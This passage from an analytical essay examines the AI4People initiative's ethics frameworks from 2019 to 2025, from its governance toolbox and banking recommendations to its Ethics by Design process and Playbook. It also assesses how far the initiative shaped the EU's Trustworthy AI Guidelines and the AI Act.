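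Pagallo and his co-authors also propose a S.M.A.R.T. (Scalable, Modular, Adaptable, Reflexive and Technologically-savvy) model of governance. Under this model, regulators should be able to expand their work by adding resources, treat different sectors differently, change the rules as they learn, keep reassessing risks, and understand the technology.

Pagallo and his co-authors call their approach "middle-out" and explain it using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR sets principles and lets companies decide how to meet them, but companies must be able to prove that they have done so. For AI, Pagallo and his co-authors want something between the GDPR's approach and self-regulation. One reason they give is that there is no list of principles that regulators could enforce in every field of AI. This is surprising, because many of the same people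 had published five principles for AI a year earlier. It supports Mittelstadt's view that agreement on principles can conceal disagreement about what to do.

A "regulatory toolbox" of 11 tools completes the report:

1. principles and legal schemes
2. digital innovation hubs
3. innovation deals
4. compliance through design
5. regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules)
6. online and alternative dispute resolution
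7. regulatory computing architectures
8. regulatory ontologies, meaning shared vocabularies that let computer systems exchange information about rules
9. monitoring
10. standards, verification and impact assessment
11. an oversight agency

Most entries are a sentence or two referring to earlier parts of the report, so a ministry could use the toolbox as a checklist but not as a manual. The agency is the most direct answer to Mittelstadt's concern about accountability. Pagallo and his co-authors see it as a "meta-regulator" that would help existing authorities deal with AI, but do not include it among their 14 priorities.

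### 2020: seven sectors, and banking in particular

For AI4People's *7 AI Global Frameworks* (2020), separate committees studied cars, banking and finance, energy, healthcare, insurance, legal services, and media and technology. Several committees organised their work around the seven requirements in the EU Guidelines rather than the five principles of 2018. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had published the Guidelines in April 2019.

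A principle can change when it is applied to a particular machine. Floridi and colleagues had written that people should always be able to take back a decision they have delegated. The automotive committee accepts this for cars that may still need a driver. For highly automated cars (level 4 on the industry's scale), it would allow an override only when that does not undermine the car's safety mechanisms, perhaps after a delay. It thinks fully automated cars (level 5) need no override, because a design that expects passengers to take over could exclude people who cannot drive and put out-of-practice drivers in control.

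The banking committee's recommendations would give the refused loan applicant more protection than the 2018 framework did. The bank should tell her if an algorithm helped make the decision. The committee says that a person must be able to review an automated refusal of a credit card, and the same reasoning would cover her loan. A named person should be responsible for each algorithm, and senior management should have ultimate responsibility. Banks should constantly check results for groups that may suffer discrimination. Regulators who have doubts about a system should hold a copy of its code so they can run it independently.

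The committee also describes two techniques for explaining a decision, LIME and SHAP. Both slightly change a model's inputs and measure how the result changes. If a slightly higher income barely changes the applicant's result but a slightly smaller debt changes it noticeably, her debt mattered more. This could give her a practical answer, although it explains only her case, not how the model works overall.

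The committee uses Apple's credit card to show how an audit can mislead. After the card launched in 2019, some women reported lower limits than men with similar finances. Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, replied that the algorithm did not depend on sex and that a third party had audited it for bias. The committee points out that a model can infer a person's sex from past transactions. Auditors who check only whether sex is an input will therefore miss this kind of discrimination.

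The committee cites Mittelstadt on hidden disagreement and admits that "fairness" has no agreed meaning in finance. It tells firms to manage bias rather than try to eliminate it, and says the choice of measure depends on the context. It also argues against adding new layers of regulation, which it says would favour big banks and technology giants over start-ups. Three of its eight members worked for founding companies of AI4People (two for Intesa Sanpaolo and one for Fujitsu), so this view deserves some caution. Still, banking has a better answer to Mittelstadt than most sectors because bank directors must already satisfy regulators that they are honest and competent. That requirement is closer to a medical licence than anything that applies to programmers in general.

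### 2024: a process for developers

AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI*, a white paper of June 2024, offers the kind of method that Mittelstadt said developers lacked. It divides the work into six phases and illustrates them with a loan-screening system for an imaginary "Bank A":

- Getting started: managers commit to the process, assign responsibilities, and list the relevant laws, ethical principles and affected people.
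- Phase 1, scoping: the project team records what the system is for and how it should work. Bank A wants to answer applicants within five minutes, suggest what they can do after a refusal, and let a loan officer intervene within ten seconds in exceptional cases.
- Phase 2, preliminary assessment: the team consults the people affected, rates the likely effects and checks whether the system is lawful. If an effect is ethically impermissible, the team should stop the project or change its purpose.
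- Phase 3, design: the team looks for requirements that the design does not meet, judges how serious each failure is and how many people it affects, and chooses controls.
- Phase 4, implementation: the team introduces the controls, tests them and corrects problems.
- Phase 5, monitoring: the team watches the system in use and adjusts it.

Much of this comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, an international standard for considering ethical values when designing systems. The white paper recommends the standard's three questions for finding out what people value, each from a different school of moral philosophy. The utilitarian question is which human, social or economic values the system would help or harm. The question from virtue ethics is how the system's widespread use could damage people's character. The question from duty ethics is which of the team's own priorities are important enough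 to preserve in society.

The standard also describes how to turn values into requirements for engineers and organisations. In the white paper's example of an insurer's pricing system, "fairness" becomes a duty to test the training data for bias and to provide a quick way to report discrimination.

Consulting the people affected makes a fixed list of principles less important. The white paper's foreword quotes the 2018 framework's "dual advantage" argument, but the paper's table of minimum ethical principles draws on EU law, the EU Guidelines and another ISO standard. The 2018 framework's five principles appear only through a reference in a footnote to the table.

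The Bank A example is less careful than the process it illustrates. The system learns from past lending decisions, which may have been discriminatory. The sample assessment sensibly records that it is unclear whether the system discriminates, and it prescribes a check for bias. But it also records "no major legal concerns", although the white paper notes elsewhere that the GDPR limits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Having a loan officer intervene only in exceptional cases might not satisfy that law.

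The process provides little of the outside accountability that Mittelstadt wanted. Companies choose whether to use it, and they rate their own systems. They share early findings on a "need-to-know" basis, so a refused applicant might never see them. Fujitsu and Airbus supported the white paper, and its list of useful toolkits includes one from Fujitsu.

It is also unclear how well the process works. The AI4People Institute names no organisation that has used it. The white paper recommends that EU institutions collect examples of ethical assessments in a database, so that companies can see what others have done.

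### 2025: the Playbook

*AI4People Playbook* (Kennedy, Chazerand and colleagues, 2025) provides 91 pages of guidance, including real-world use cases, practical activities and a list of resources. Edinburgh Law School's *New playbook for a proportional approach to ethical AI requirements* (2026) traces the Playbook's ideas to six earlier AI4People workshops. The institute presented the Playbook on 2 December 2025 at a summit it organised with Atomium. Speakers included Kilian Gross of the Commission's AI Office, the MEP Kristian Vigenin and the chief executive of Fujitsu Research of Europe. The summit's purpose, like that of the 2019 report, was to turn ethical principles into practical governance.

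The AI4People Institute says that organisations can apply AI ethics "proportionally, regardless of how your AI system is classified", most likely referring to the AI Act's classification of systems by risk. A company with few legal duties for its product would then still consider the product's ethical effects, but would do only as much work as those effects justify. The 2024 white paper, which five of the Playbook's ten authors worked on, similarly advises companies to match their controls to the likely impact of a failure.

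Proportionality could make ethical review affordable for a small company, but under it a company that underestimates the harm its product can do will put in too little work. The institute's summary of the Playbook gives no scale for deciding how much work is enough, and nobody outside the company has to check its judgement.

The institute describes the Playbook as a "beta version" and invites comments from users. On its home page, it reports around 261,000 page views and downloads of the 2018 paper, but does not say how many organisations have used the Playbook or the Ethics by Design process, or with what results. Readership figures do not measure what developers do after reading the principles, which is the subject of Mittelstadt's objection.

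## Influence on the EU's ethics guidelines and the AI Act

The AI4People Institute claims that the European Commission's Expert Group on AI "fully adopted" the 2018 framework, and that the process that led to the AI Act originated with the framework. Atomium-EISMD claims that the Commission created the Expert Group "following the advice of AI4People".

Influence here could mean that the same people worked on both texts, that the Expert Group borrowed wording or ideas, or that AI4People caused a decision the EU would not otherwise have taken. Shared members and borrowed text are visible in documents. Causation is much harder to show, and the claim about the AI Act depends on it.

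### Four authors among 52 experts

The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) lists all 52 members of the Expert Group. Four of them, Luciano Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, were among the 13 people who wrote the 2018 paper. Atomium-EISMD says that "many" of AI4People's scientific members took part, though these four are fewer than a third of the 13. Google, a founding member of AI4People, also had a seat.

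People connected with at least two of the six lists that AI4People had combined could also make their case directly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which developed the Asilomar principles, was a member too. At the first meeting, which Floridi missed, a representative of the European Group on Ethics presented that group's statement on AI.

### Five principles become four

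The Expert Group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* can fairly be said to have adopted AI4People's five principles. The draft was published on 18 December 2018, 22 days after AI4People's paper appeared. The group listed all five principles in the same order and wrote that AI4People had "proposed and justified" them. Four footnotes cite the paper, one of them for the word "explicability".

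The Expert Group may have seen AI4People's work before it was published. It counted 45 principles in AI4People's six sources, while the published paper has 47. The word "explicability" also appears in the European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018), two months before the paper came out. Cowls and Floridi had already set out the five principles in their June draft.

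But the Expert Group changed what some of the principles meant. Autonomy in the 2018 framework mainly concerns people who delegate decisions, while in the December draft it has more to do with the people those decisions affect. Under the draft, they should have a right to know that they are dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw, which would help a loan applicant more than the 2018 version would. The draft also adds an economic side to beneficence by including "wealth maximization" among the ways AI can improve well-being. And it bases the principles on the fundamental rights in EU law, whereas Floridi and colleagues had started from medical ethics.

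The Expert Group received more than 500 comments on the draft and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In the final version, the group dropped one of the draft's principles and renamed three.

| 2018 framework | December 2018 draft | EU Guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Beneficence | No equivalent principle |
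| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm |
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice | Justice | Fairness |
| Explicability | Explicability | Explicability |

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, lists beneficence among its most controversial topics in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She recalls that members often did not split into industry, academic and civil society camps. She does not explain why the group left beneficence out. One possible reason is that a duty to do good is hard to impose on every product. A video game, for example, may harm nobody and still do little for human flourishing.

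The omission matters because beneficence supports the 2018 framework's case against underusing AI.

"Fully adopted" is therefore wrong for the final text. It is also wrong for the 20 action points, because the EU Guidelines address people who develop and use AI, and the Expert Group advised governments in a separate document. Floridi himself made a more modest claim in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* in May 2019, writing that AI4People's research had "informed" the principles and citing the December draft as evidence. The University of Oxford directs readers of its case study to pages 11 and 12 of the final version "for references to Floridi", but doesn't say whether these are references to the AI4People paper.

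The Expert Group's more practical contribution was a list of seven requirements, which it derived from the four remaining principles:

1. Human agency and oversight
2. Technical robustness and safety, including security, accuracy and a fallback plan
3. Privacy and data governance
4. Transparency, including traceability and explanations
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including accessibility
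6. Societal and environmental well-being
7. Accountability, including audits and redress

The sixth requirement in the EU Guidelines retains part of AI4People's principle of beneficence, and the two parts of explicability become separate requirements. The Expert Group went further than AI4People on conflicts between principles. The EU Guidelines say that if developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in that form.

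### Metzinger's charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Expert Group, attacked its work as soon as it came out. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he called the result a case of "ethical white-washing" and a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. In extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he dismissed "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

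Metzinger's most specific complaint concerned "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the text would have ruled out. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that industry representatives pushed to remove the term, and that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. It counts 23 company representatives among the 52 experts. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) supports Metzinger's account. Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on passages for the EU Guidelines that the final text omitted.

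Smuha gives several replies:

- The group had to agree by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others.
- Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but all of them signed and nobody dissented.
- The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted law should have complained to the Commission.
- The final text does treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute.

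The reply about consensus is weaker than it looks, because members who cannot impose a text can still block one, which is what AlgorithmWatch describes. Declaring dignity absolute also leaves open which uses of AI violate it, a question a red line would have settled.

Floridi, who disclosed that he was a member of the Expert Group, also answered the critics. He argued that both law and ethics are necessary, and that ethics can help shape new laws. Companies could choose whichever of more than 70 sets of AI principles suited them, and he thought an authoritative European standard would make that harder. But he also wrote that regulation may sometimes be premature or "stifle valuable innovation", which is close to the attitude that critics of ethics washing suspected.

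The AI Act is evidence against the fear that the EU Guidelines would take the place of law. Since February 2025 it has banned some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. This does not resolve Metzinger's complaint about how the group dropped its red lines in 2019.

### What came before the framework

The claim that AI4People started the EU's regulatory process depends on the order of events:

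- **October 2017:** The European Council, made up of the EU's national leaders, asks the Commission for a European approach to AI.
- **20 February 2018:** AI4People holds its public launch.
- **9 March 2018:** The Commission invites applications to join the Expert Group.
- **25 April 2018:** The Commission publishes its AI strategy.
- **27 June 2018:** The Expert Group meets for the first time.
- **26 November 2018:** AI4People's paper appears.
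- **18 December 2018:** The Expert Group publishes its draft.
- **8 April 2019:** The Expert Group presents the EU Guidelines.
- **26 June 2019:** The Expert Group publishes its policy recommendations.
- **19 February 2020:** The Commission publishes a White Paper on AI.
- **April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.

The Expert Group had been meeting for five months when the paper came out, although Atomium-EISMD calls the framework "the starting point" for the group. The Commission had already said in a March 2018 press release that the group's guidelines would build on the European Group's statement. Its April strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), repeats this and adds that the guidelines will take inspiration from similar efforts. AI4People had no list of principles yet, and the strategy's international examples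 are the lists from Asilomar, Montreal and the trade union federation UNI Global.

It is harder to rule out that someone from AI4People privately advised the Commission to create the group. AI4People launched 17 days before the call for applications, and one of the speakers at the launch was Roberto Viola, whose department later ran the Expert Group. But Atomium-EISMD offers no document showing that anyone gave this advice, and neither the press release nor the April strategy mentions AI4People. Smuha names the European Group's statement as the Expert Group's first theoretical input and mentions AI4People in a footnote beside other non-governmental projects.

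The Expert Group had also settled on its central idea before the paper appeared. At its September workshop, it was already organising the guidelines around "Trusted AI", which some experts wanted to call "trustworthy" instead. AI4People therefore influenced the EU Guidelines mainly through the choice and naming of principles, though the Commission would almost certainly have had guidelines without it.

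### From guidelines to binding rules

The EU Guidelines helped shape the AI Act. In its June 2019 policy recommendations, the Expert Group called on the EU to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission described the minimum requirements for high-risk systems as derived from the EU Guidelines.

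The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but do not create duties, also refer to the EU Guidelines. One recital describes the Expert Group's seven requirements as non-binding ethical principles, but gives the "risk-based approach" as the basis for the binding rules, so that duties depend on how much harm a system could do. The recital does not mention AI4People, and its seven principles are not the five that AI4People set out in 2018.

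For high-risk systems, the Act turns much of the Expert Group's list into law. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, give users information, allow for human oversight, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. The Act leaves societal and environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes.

The framework therefore influenced the AI Act indirectly. AI4People influenced the principles, the Expert Group derived requirements from a revised version of them, and the Commission used those requirements in part of the law. The Act also had other causes. Smuha notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. Even the Expert Group's influence was not assured. Two of its ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in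 Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts in its 2020 White Paper.

Atomium-EISMD also says that AI4People's 2020 report on seven sectors "contributed to the drafting" of the AI Act, but it does not identify any provision that came from the report.

Many of the binding rules do not apply yet. The bans have applied since February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Most high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the digital omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

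### Redress, an agency and test zones in late 2026

Some of the 2018 action points resemble what the EU has since set up, but this is weak evidence of influence because the same ideas were circulating in Brussels before the paper appeared.

Point 7 was a proposal for better redress, including an AI ombudsperson and compulsory insurance for some products. The EU has created neither for AI. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives no right to compensation. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss alone, so it would not help a woman whose bank had unfairly refused her a loan. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI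 liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

Liability reform and the idea of an ombudsperson had both been discussed before November 2018. In April, the Commission was examining whether its liability rules suited AI, and in September, participants in the Expert Group's workshop suggested that people would trust AI more if they could turn to an ombudsman.

The closest match to the new EU agency for AI proposed in point 9 is the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024. A Scientific Panel of independent experts advises it and can warn it about dangerous general-purpose models. This provides some of the scientific supervision that Floridi and colleagues wanted. But they based their proposal on the European Medicines Agency, a separate body that evaluates a whole sector, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission and mainly supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise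 most other systems. The Act comes closer to point 9 on monitoring, since it requires providers of high-risk systems to track how those systems perform after release and report serious incidents.

Point 16 proposed "de-regulated special zones" for testing. The AI Act requires every member state to provide at least one regulatory sandbox, which is a programme rather than a place, and most laws still apply inside it. Companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines, but they remain liable for harm to others. Point 16 left open whether the people affected must agree to the testing. Under the Act, companies generally need participants' informed consent for tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The idea of sandboxes also predated point 16. Commission officials told the Expert Group in June 2018 that policy on creating them was needed.

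### Academic reach

The framework's success among academics is easier to establish. Springer, the paper's publisher, counts about 2,517 citations, more than two and a half times as many as Scopus, so the figure means little without the name of the database. Both counts include papers that cite the framework to criticise it. The AI4People Institute does not date its citation counts, but they appear on a page that describes the Playbook's launch, so they are probably from December 2025 or later.

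Oxford's case study cites letters as evidence of wider influence. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, wrote that Floridi's work had a "major impact" on government, business and academia. The president of the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life credited Floridi with an influential contribution to the Rome Call, a 2020 statement on AI ethics that Microsoft and IBM signed. Both are well informed, but Oxford chose their letters to support its own case, and Clement-Jones had written an article on AI ethics with Floridi the year before. They were also praising Floridi's work in general, and the framework is only one part of that work.

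Researchers still use the fifth principle, explicability, as in a health-law article on AI-powered healthcare. They also still dispute the need for explanations, as Babic and colleagues did in 2026.
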